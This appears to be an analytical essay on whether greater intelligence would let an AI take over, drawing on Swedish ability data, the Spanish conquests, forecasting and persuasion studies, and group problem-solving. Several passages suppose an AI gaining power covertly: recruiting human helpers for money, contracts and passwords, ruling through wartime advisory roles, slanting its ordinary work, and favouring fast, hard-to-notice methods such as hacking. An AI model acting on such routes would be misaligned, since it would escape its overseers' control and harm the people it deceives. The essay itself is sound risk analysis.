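| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Earnings (thousand kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
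| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |

People who run large organisations are cleverer than average but less clever than doctors. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman use this comparison to argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy. The comparison doesn't show that a doctor would make a poor mayor, since many doctors may never have wanted the job.

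A modest difference in average scores can also mean a large difference in people's chances of gaining power. If the IQ scores of members of parliament follow a bell curve as wide as everyone else's, a man with an IQ of 130 is about five times as likely to enter parliament as a man with an IQ of 100. But parliament has only 349 seats, so almost no men with an IQ of 130 will ever sit in it. Intelligence clearly helps people gain power, but not nearly enough to put the most intelligent people in charge.

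### Whether people are too alike

Supporters of the dominance argument can object that all these people have roughly the same brain. Height may be a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, because nearly all of them are tall, but it would matter a great deal if children joined the game. Likewise, intelligence might seem unimportant among humans only because they differ so little in it.

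Statisticians have a standard correction for this problem, called range restriction. Let r be the correlation between ability and success in the group they observed, and let U be the spread of ability in a wider group divided by the spread in the observed one. The correlation in the wider group is then

r' = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²).

If the correlation between ability and success is 0.3 among humans, and including AI systems makes the spread of ability five times as wide, the new correlation would be (0.3 × 5) / √(1 − 0.09 + 2.25), or about 0.84. Ability would then account for about 71 per cent of the variation in success, compared with 9 per cent among humans alone.

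Even a weak correlation grows quickly when cognitive scores vary more. Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between men's cognitive scores and a measure of their earnings relative to people of similar age, education and line of work. If the scores varied five times as much, the correlation would rise to about 0.65.

The formula assumes that each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to success, however much ability someone already has. The two sides disagree about whether this holds far above the human range. Among people of ordinary height, taller apple pickers can reach more apples, but someone twice as tall as the tree has no advantage over someone who can just reach the top. The Swedish evidence doesn't settle this, because researchers disagree about the shape of the relationship between ability and success even among humans. The formula also assumes that everything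 else affecting success varies as much in the wider group as in the observed one. This is doubtful for AI systems, which may all lack rights that nearly every human has.

Grace disputes the objection's premise that people are nearly identical in ability. In chess, the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. The gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, although this range comes from guesses on an internet forum. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. If the human range is this wide in other tasks too, and the most able people still don't run the world, the objection is much weaker.

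Chess is an imperfect example because much of the gap between grandmasters and most amateurs comes from thousands of hours of practice, not general intelligence. Chess still shows that people with similar brains can perform very differently.

### Two small armies

The history of conquest may be a better guide than people's careers to what an AI could do against resistance, because conquerors are not bound by the laws that protect people from cleverer rivals in ordinary working life. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo used the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru to argue that a small force can defeat a much larger one without an enormous lead in technology. He warned that he was not a historian.

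Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a visitor, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city's inhabitants rebelled in 1520, and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and captured the city.

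Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him captive. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. He then killed the emperor, allied with some of the Inca generals and installed puppet rulers. One of these rulers, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spaniards did not complete the conquest until 1572.

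Kokotajlo attributes part of the conquistadors' success to steel armour, horses and guns. But gunpowder was scarce and armoured men could still die, so he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy. They knew when they could break a promise and how to win allies, and their opponents often misjudged them. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

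This explanation doesn't require the Spaniards to have been more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. Kokotajlo thinks their skill came from experience, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. He suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience. That is possible, but the conquests aren't evidence either way, because neither side was more intelligent than the other.

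The evidence of Spanish cunning also needs some caution, since much of it comes from the conquerors' own letters and memoirs. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that these writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they fought. Similar expeditions could also fail badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four survived.

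### Disease and local allies

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) popularised the view that European diseases were a large part of why the conquerors succeeded. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor before Pizarro arrived, and his death led to a civil war between his sons. In Mexico, smallpox seems to have come with the force sent to arrest Cortés, which landed after he had captured the emperor. Smallpox therefore can't explain the capture, but it did strike before the final siege.

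Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, and that the city's defenders still fought hard. He also points to the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized major ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 without help from plague. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons. But he had excellent ships and more support from home, and he was trying to hold ports, not rule whole empires.

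Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), also emphasise the Spaniards' local allies. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, at most about one in 80 soldiers on Cortés's side was Spanish, and perhaps only one in 200. Many of the others came from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs, and may have thought they were using Cortés for their own ends. Kokotajlo agrees that the allies were crucial but counts winning them over as part of the Spaniards' diplomatic skill. Given how few Spaniards there were, it is very unlikely that they could have taken the city alone, however good their strategy was.

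### What the conquests imply for AI

If Kokotajlo is right about technology and cunning, an AI would not need miraculous inventions to take control. Better software for drones, cyberattacks, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough. It also would not need to know much about the world at first. Cortés knew little about Mexico when he arrived but learned quickly, and an AI might do the same.

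If disease was decisive in the conquests, an AI would need much more luck. It would have to act during a war, pandemic or other disaster that had already weakened governments, or cause one itself. Kokotajlo accepts that his conclusion might then apply only in times of chaos. In that case, the conquests give little reason to fear an AI that is only moderately more capable than people and faces stable, well-prepared states.

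The importance of local allies also implies that an AI without an army could gain power by joining an existing human conflict, which is probably the most relevant implication for such an AI. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. The group with AI advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are effectively in charge and use the people who obey them to control everyone else. In this scenario, divisions among humans matter at least as much as the AI's intelligence, and people could reduce the danger by agreeing not to give AI systems such a role.

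### What an AI could get from people

Cortés began with armed men, ships and a king he could claim to represent, which is more than an AI would have. An AI running on a company's computers owns nothing, cannot vote or sign a contract, and depends on hardware that the company can switch off. It also doesn't automatically know military secrets or what happens in private meetings. Grace points out that AI systems will probably not receive wages, so the money from their work will go to their owners. People may also distrust AI systems, which makes it harder for them to find allies.

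People could close most of these gaps by cooperating with the AI. A person could open a bank account and spend the money as the AI advised. A company director could sign contracts the AI had drafted, which would give it many of the practical benefits of legal standing. An employee could provide a password or access to a laboratory. These people would not have to want an AI to rule the world, or even know they were helping it, because an instruction to move money or order equipment could look like ordinary business. An AI might also gain influence through its normal work. Grace gives the example of a system that writes good advertisements but shapes them to advance its own goals slightly.

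Weapons would be harder to get, because armed forces restrict access to them and usually require several people to agree before using the most dangerous ones. Trust would take time to build, unless the AI could win it by persuasion. Researchers can test its persuasiveness in experiments. Grace describes a future in which AI systems have no property or votes but speak so movingly about their suffering as an oppressed minority that people are constantly tempted to give them power. The main protection in her scenario is that most people understand what these systems want.

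Power that depends on other people's cooperation is less secure than power held directly. A helper can close the bank account, a court can freeze the company's assets, and an officer can refuse an order. An AI that relied on such people would have to keep them willing or ignorant for as long as it needed them. The Spaniards eventually broke their treaties with their local allies and took control of the whole region. An AI could do something similar only once it had computers, electricity and income that its helpers couldn't take away.

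## How much room there is above human ability

An AI that starts without money, weapons or legal rights would have to make up for lacking them by being much better than people at something useful. How much better it could become depends on headroom, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. A task has an intelligence ceiling if, beyond some level, more intelligence brings little or no gain. AI Impacts points out that people might not be at much of a disadvantage if they were already near the ceiling at many skills, perhaps with help from specialised AI. The disadvantage would be serious if they were far below the ceiling at many important skills.

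Grace guesses that there is a lot of room above human ability overall, but she doesn't think this is obvious, and the amount varies from task to task.

### Why headroom varies

People already do some tasks almost perfectly. No machine can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because correct play always secures at least a draw. In other tasks, people have obtained most of the possible value. Grace gives the example of forks, which are useful mainly because they have prongs on the end of a handle. An AI might improve forks much faster than human designers do, but if today's forks are 95 per cent as good as a fork can be, the best possible fork is only about 5 per cent better.

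A task can also leave little room above human ability because it is too hard for anyone. Some calculations would take longer than the age of the universe on any computer, and some systems are so sensitive to small disturbances that nobody can predict them for long. A superintelligence would fail at these tasks too, though it would get somewhat further than a human.

There is probably a lot of room above human ability in tasks where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, someone could have predicted that machines would be far faster at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads and storing digits is not hard in itself. Grace suspects that much human thinking is similarly clumsy. When she thinks about macroeconomics, for example, she seems to use her intuitions about water. There is also a lot of room in tasks where thinking takes up most of the time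 and finishing twice as fast is worth twice as much.

In competitive work, a lawyer, advertiser or general needs to be better than the opponent, so no fixed level of skill is enough if the opponent keeps improving. An AI could therefore gain a large advantage over human rivals. But if both sides use equally good AI, the gains may cancel out. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with everything ending up as it was before.

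### A worked example from chess

Chess shows how an activity can have a ceiling that is still far above human players. If one player has a rating lead of D points on the Elo scale, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99.

Strong players draw more often as they improve, and most experts believe that a perfectly played game would end in a draw. Suppose that 95 per cent of games between a perfect player and a nearly perfect one are draws, and that the perfect player wins the rest. This draw rate is only an illustration, since nobody has a perfect player to test. The perfect player would score 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.525 per game. The rating lead that produces this score is

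D = 400 × log₁₀(0.525 / 0.475),

or about 17 points. If only 80 per cent of the games were draws, the lead would be about 70 points. Either way, a player could go from nearly perfect to perfect and hardly gain any rating against this opponent.

The best chess programs may already be close to that ceiling, but they are rated hundreds of points above the world champion. The dominance argument depends more on how far people are below the ceiling than on how far today's machines are. Grace suggests that someone might estimate the rating of perfect play from the theory of the game, though she doesn't know what it would be.

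Even a perfect chess player can't win from every position. A good club player would probably beat one that started without its queen and both rooks. Similarly, an AI that was perfect at strategy could lose to people who began with enough of the world's resources.

### Running out of test questions

AI systems often reach the highest possible score on a test, which can be mistaken for the limit of the subject. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest of them. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent. Epoch AI later released a corrected set of 43 problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), in an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

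In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the system then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems. The two percentages come from different sets of problems, so they don't measure progress exactly, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

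The later score shows that this test can't measure further progress, because a system that can only just solve these 43 problems would get the same score as one that could solve much harder ones. Mathematics itself has no maximum score, since each proof raises new questions, and the test doesn't measure skill at deciding which questions are worth asking. Anyone who took the earlier score of 5 per cent as a sign that AI was near its limit in mathematics would have been wrong within 14 months.

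### Limits from chaos

The best case for firm limits on ability comes from physics. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe, and could therefore calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no real intelligence could do this, however much computing power it had, because it would have to measure the world first, and measurements always contain some error.

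In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. In an example from AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc. If the player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, the uncertainty is as large as a disc after 12 bounces, because 12 fivefold increases multiply it by about 244 million. A player who could somehow measure a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces.

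The same reasoning applies to any system in which errors grow at a steady rate. If an error of size ε doubles every T days, it reaches a size Δ that spoils the prediction after

T × log₂(Δ/ε) days.

Halving the initial error therefore adds only T days to the forecast, however good the forecast already was. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Quantum physics also limits how precisely anyone can measure a particle's position and motion together, so forecasts can't keep improving forever.

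Much about chaotic systems is still predictable. Past records give a good idea of how many rainy days Paris will have next June, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns of this sort that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, even the averages change unpredictably, which limits prediction further.

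Human behaviour may also be chaotic. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though they don't always, and nobody knows how unpredictable this makes a whole brain. If it makes the brain very unpredictable, an AI would find it harder to control a particular person precisely over a long period, but it might still be very good at influencing people on average.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A burglar, for example, doesn't need to predict when a family will be out, because he can wait until he sees them leave. Similarly, good pinball players score mostly from the parts of the table where they can predict the ball. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could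 do, but argues that such an AI could still outsmart humanity and take over.

This objection seems right. Chaos rules out very long and detailed plans, such as one that depends on a particular minister resigning in a particular week three years from now. It doesn't rule out plans that an AI revises as it learns more, and human opponents face the same uncertainty. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human experts, whose skill it divides into mental simulation and pattern recognition. It similarly concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI still has substantial room to improve on people.

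### Limits from computation

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers hardly help. Suppose a delivery driver wants the shortest round trip through 30 towns. There are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need far longer than the age of the universe to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about two more towns in the same time.

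But nobody has to check every route, because mathematicians have found ways to rule out enormous numbers of them at once. By 2006 they had found a tour through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. For everyday deliveries, a route within 1 per cent of the shortest is good enough. Proofs that a type of problem is intractable usually concern its hardest cases, so we can learn little from them about the cases that people, or an AI, need to solve. Codes that protect bank accounts are an important exception, because their designers choose hard cases.

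### How far ahead AI can forecast the weather

Grace gave the weather as an example of a task with little headroom, guessing in 2022 that AI probably couldn't predict it much further ahead than humans could. "Humans" here has to include forecasters with supercomputers, which use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. An AI weather model instead uses about 40 years of past weather to learn how the atmosphere usually changes over the next few hours, then applies this repeatedly to forecast further ahead.

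Neural-network weather models have already beaten one pessimistic expectation. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed a search for a past day resembling today, but a neural network can learn general patterns from days that don't closely resemble it.

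The improvement in practice has been solid but modest. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts in 2025 alongside those from its physics-based model. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system's errors are 5 to 15 per cent smaller for most variables, out to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, the improvement gives up to one extra day of warning. The system also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, but tends to underestimate their strength.

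*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) seemed to show that weather forecasts could stay useful well beyond the traditional limit of two weeks. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that contains errors. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, from a past date, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting estimate to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Over 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a more precise version with 61 starting times, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

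Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather being forecast. At most, they show that a starting estimate exists from which a very long forecast would succeed. The adjusted estimates reduced GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62 per cent, but reduced that of a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 per cent. Some of the adjustments must therefore have made up for GraphCast's own faults, and not just for errors in the data.

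Their next paper made the original result harder to interpret. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, compared adjusting the starting data with adjusting GraphCast itself. Over 36 starting dates, these were the reductions in error across the ten-day forecasts:

| What they adjusted | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 79% |
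| Model only | 76% |
| Starting data and model together | 80% |
| Model, with a new adjustment for each day | 87% |

Changing the model worked about as well as changing the data, so a better forecast couldn't show whether the model or the data had been wrong. The daily adjustments worked best, but they could also most easily fit the accidents of one stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim write that this makes their earlier view, that the 30-day result was evidence of a longer limit to prediction, less certain.

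The researchers also tried accepting a change to the starting data only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The average improvement in Pangu-Weather rose from 14 to 21 per cent, while GraphCast's improvement from the new starting data alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent. Better starting data may therefore help real forecasts, but probably by much less than the original 86 per cent. Even this test used knowledge of the later weather, which real forecasters don't have.

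Another reason for caution is that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues. In the real atmosphere, very small errors should grow fastest at small scales and then spread to larger ones. The researchers blame training data that leave out small, fast movements of air. When they ran the version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time instead of 24, small errors grew in a way much closer to physics-based models. But its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

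Leaving out detail seems to make AI better at predicting large weather patterns, but it also makes it doubtful that an AI model can be used to measure how far ahead the butterfly effect allows anyone to forecast. Vonich and Hakim respond that their adjusted forecasts matched the real weather rather than the output of another model, so small errors may affect large patterns less than meteorologists had thought. The doubts in their later paper weaken this argument, but the question is still open.

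Beyond two weeks, the most promising systems predict less detail. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and did better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now rival physics-based ones to about a month ahead when researchers score them on the probabilities they give. Such a forecast might predict that the third week of March will probably be wetter than usual, but not whether it will rain on the Thursday.

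Grace's guess has held up so far for day-to-day weather. AI has made forecasts more accurate and much cheaper, but it hasn't extended them by weeks. Beucler and colleagues add that AI models still depend on physics-based models for most of their training and starting data, and can do worse than those models on record-breaking extremes. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading AI models for a simulated year and describe how such models fail on long runs. Their output may grow without limit, drift away from realistic values or stop reproducing the seasons.

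### Predicting elections and other events

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect little room above human ability in human affairs too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI can far surpass people at few real-world tasks, as it has at chess. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

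Their reason is that some error is irreducible, because events depend partly on chance. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If a candidate really has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the best forecast is 0.6, and its average score is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 scores 0.25. Even a perfect forecaster would hardly beat ignorance on a question like this.

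The weak point in the argument is that chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that reading every local newspaper would reveal whether the candidate's chance was really 90 per cent or 30 per cent, and that the two were equally likely. The average chance is still 60 per cent, but a forecaster who had read the newspapers would score 0.15 on average. An AI can read far more than any team of people, so the limit for human forecasters may not apply to AI. Forecasting contests can test how much useful information people have overlooked.

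In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a continuing contest on predicting future events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, did better than the best AI model in the comparison, GPT-4.5. After adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, their Brier score was 0.081 and GPT-4.5's was 0.101, where lower is better. The institute's straight-line projection was that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a wide margin of error.

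That result fitted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it is weak evidence about current systems because GPT-4.5 is now an old model. A tie between AI and superforecasters wouldn't refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not do meaningfully better. The strongest test would compare AI with well-organised human teams on the same questions, at the same time and with the same access to news. If AI pulled steadily ahead of such teams, that would show that people had not been close to the limit of forecasting accuracy.

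### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to their view. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI changed people's attitudes more than members of the public, elite competitive debaters or professional canvassers did.

The canvassers are the most interesting comparison because persuasion was their job. The researchers recruited 19 of them from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI moved attitudes by 5.9 points more (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 7.5), so it was nearly twice as persuasive.

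In a further experiment, the AI and the professional canvassers asked people to give real money to charity, and the AI was nearly three times as effective at raising donations. This matters because people may tell a researcher they agree with an argument without being willing to act on it.

The comparison has limits. All the conversations took place in text, which suits a system that can write a long, well-informed reply in seconds. Canvassers may rely on tone of voice and eye contact, and might do better in person. Nineteen people from one firm are also a small sample of the profession.

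The experiments also didn't quite test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, because the donor may be glad to have given the money. Persuading employees to hand over a password, when doing so could get them fired, would be a better test. Still, the results make it hard to believe that skilled people are close to the limit of persuasion in general. In text conversations, the limit is plausibly at least twice what these professionals achieved.

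An AI could get help from people without having to predict or control any particular person. If it approached 1,000 employees and raised the share who cooperated from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it would have three helpers instead of one. But anyone who refused could report it, and people may become harder to persuade once they know what AI can do. Grace expects a similar response to advertising, with "much better immune responses" soon following much better ads.

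### How long AI stays near the human level

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. As part of this case, MIRI's *The Problem* argues that human ability doesn't limit how capable AI can become. Human brains didn't evolve to do science, and they had to fit through the birth canal. An AI company can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

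These facts make it very unlikely that the human brain is the best possible thinking machine, but they don't show how much better a machine could do at a given task. A brain that ran ten million times faster would still draw at noughts and crosses and would still not know next month's weather. But at tasks where it's possible to do better than humans, it would be a strange coincidence if progress stopped at the level of the best humans.

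MIRI also argues that AI tends to pass through the range of human ability quickly. Within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself the game from scratch and within three days was far stronger than any human.

Critics accept that AI can exceed human ability but dispute that it does so this quickly. Progress in Go looks sudden partly because the comparison starts with professionals, who are all very strong. AlphaGo Zero came about eight years after the first programs that could give a decent amateur a game. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from comparable with human players to far stronger than any of them. AI has also been writing essays and code at a standard comparable to people's for several years.

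The length of this period matters because people could use it to study the systems, improve their defences and do safety research with AI's help. Some of MIRI's defenders doubt that this would help much. They argue that people might learn little about an AI strong enough to take over by studying a weaker one, even if the weaker one behaved well or failed in obvious ways. The critics reply that several years alongside human-level AI would change the world so much that any account of the risk should include them.

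MIRI expects weaker systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, which makes it hard to say when an AI has reached human level. A system could be far better than people at mathematics and somewhat better at persuasion, but able to predict the weather only a day further ahead than they can.

### Contests and waiting times

An AI doesn't need a lot of headroom if it can keep a small advantage in a long contest. Suppose two sides compete for 100 equal stakes. In each round the winner takes one stake from the loser, and they go on until one side has everything. If the stronger side wins 52.5 per cent of the rounds and starts with k stakes, its chance of taking them all is

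(1 − r^k) / (1 − r^100), where r = 0.475 / 0.525.

| Stakes at the start | Chance with no advantage | Chance with a 52.5% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 25 | 25% | 92% |
| 50 | 50% | 99% |

A side with a slight edge in each round will almost certainly win if both sides start with equal resources. But if it starts with almost nothing, it will usually lose what little it has before the edge adds up. An AI with few resources would therefore need a larger edge, a lucky start or human helpers.

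The advantage also has to last, because the contest takes more than 1,000 rounds on average if the stronger side starts with 10 stakes. If the weaker side learns to play equally well along the way, each side's chance of winning from then on is its current share of the stakes. Real opponents can also form alliances, change the rules or refuse to keep playing, which this simple model doesn't allow.

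Physical work limits even a perfect thinker. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and an AI thinks s times faster than people do, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

A medical project might take ten years, with four spent on thinking and six on growing cells, treating patients and waiting for results. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, so the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Grace therefore expects science to become "lightning fast" only where thinking is the main bottleneck, and she gives medicine as an example of a field where it is not.

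A very intelligent system could get some results sooner by choosing better experiments, running many of them at once, or using simulations in place of laboratory work. But a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years still takes five years, unless some earlier sign turns out to be a reliable substitute. Factories and power stations also take time to build.

An AI trying to gain control would therefore have reason to prefer methods that involve little waiting, such as breaking into computers or winning over employees. A plan that depended on new weapons or factories would take longer and be easier for people to notice.

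## What groups can do that individuals cannot, for humans and for AIs

People seldom develop new weapons alone. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. It needed that much labour even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence. Grace thinks it plausible that a few people kept the project from needing twice as much, though she suspects they were mostly running it rather than doing the science. She says that anyone who expects a system somewhat cleverer than one person to make better weapons than such a project is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

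She makes a similar point about technology in general. Someone twice as clever as everyone else doesn't have technology twice as good, because one person adds almost nothing to what society already knows. The clever person can only buy a larger share of the same technology.

These points are reassuring only if AI systems can't form large groups of their own. Whether they can do so depends on what makes human groups effective.

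### How a group outperforms its members

Dividing up work lets a group use more knowledge than one person could learn. Nobody could master everything that goes into a modern airliner, but one engineer can specialise in the wings while another works on the brakes.

Groups can also average out their members' errors. Francis Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, examined 787 guesses from a competition at a livestock fair, where people had to say how much an ox would weigh once a butcher had prepared it. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. If each guess is typically off by σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n guesses is typically off by

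σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose 100 people estimate a weight, and each is typically wrong by 20 kilograms. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by only 2 kilograms. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because they all learned the same misleading rule, the average will typically be wrong by about 10 kilograms, and adding a million more people would hardly reduce that error.

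Members can also check one another's reasoning. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. If each member had a 9 per cent chance of solving it alone, only about 40 per cent of the groups would have included someone who could, so the discussion itself must have helped.

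Finally, a group can search in parallel. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,

or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 people it is over 99 per cent. But if each person has no chance at all, the group has none either, however large it is.

People solve problems much more reliably when they share partial results. If a problem has ten steps and each person has a 50 per cent chance of working out each step, someone working alone solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. Among 1,000 people working separately, there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one will finish. Ten people who tell one another about each completed step have a 99 per cent chance. In cumulative culture, people share partial results in the same way across generations.

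### Where adding people stops helping

Larger groups have to spend more time on coordination. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while 50 people form 1,225. Suppose that each member loses 1 per cent of their working time for every colleague they need to keep informed. A group of 50 would then do as much work as about 25 people who lost no time this way, and a group of 100 would do as much as one. Real organisations avoid this by forming small teams and having managers pass information between them, but managing takes time too, and messages get lost.

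Better coordination doesn't help a group if a task requires a step that no member can take. In a footnote, Grace imagines that several people can solve level-9 mathematics problems but nobody can solve a level-10 problem. Society then can't solve one either. The first AI to do so would be only slightly better than the best human, but it would surpass all of humanity at that task.

This is consistent with the lesson of the Manhattan Project, because the two cases involve different kinds of problem. Building a bomb could be split into thousands of jobs, each of which somebody could do. A level-10 problem, as Grace describes it, can't be split into level-9 parts. *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein discovered but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have.

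A commenter on the article, which is from the introductory website AISafety.info, disagrees and sees no reason why a sufficiently clever organisation of ordinary minds couldn't reach the same depth as a greater one. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, partly supports this. About 100 mathematicians took several decades to complete the proof, which runs to thousands of pages, and no individual could realistically have written it all. But the work also depended on Daniel Gorenstein, who in 1972 set out a 16-step plan for finishing it. Sometimes few people, or none, can find a way to divide a problem.

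### Crowds against chess champions

Chess is hard to play as a group because every move has to fit into one plan. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely regarded as the world's best player, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four strong young players recommended moves, the public discussed them and voted, and the team played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

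Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players. Many World Team members used chess engines, which are programs that search for the best move, and some spread the calculations across many computers. The engines of the time were useful for much of the game, but the moves they suggested in part of the endgame were worthless.

The World Team played better as it became more organised. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, kept a running record of the moves people had suggested and the flaws others had found in them. This prevented a lot of duplicated work, and even grandmasters began sending her ideas. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

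Later computer analysis showed that the position after move 50 was a draw with correct play. On move 54, the other three advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the voters chose Krush's move, which lost. Trusting one adviser had helped thousands of people coordinate, but it also led them to adopt her mistake.

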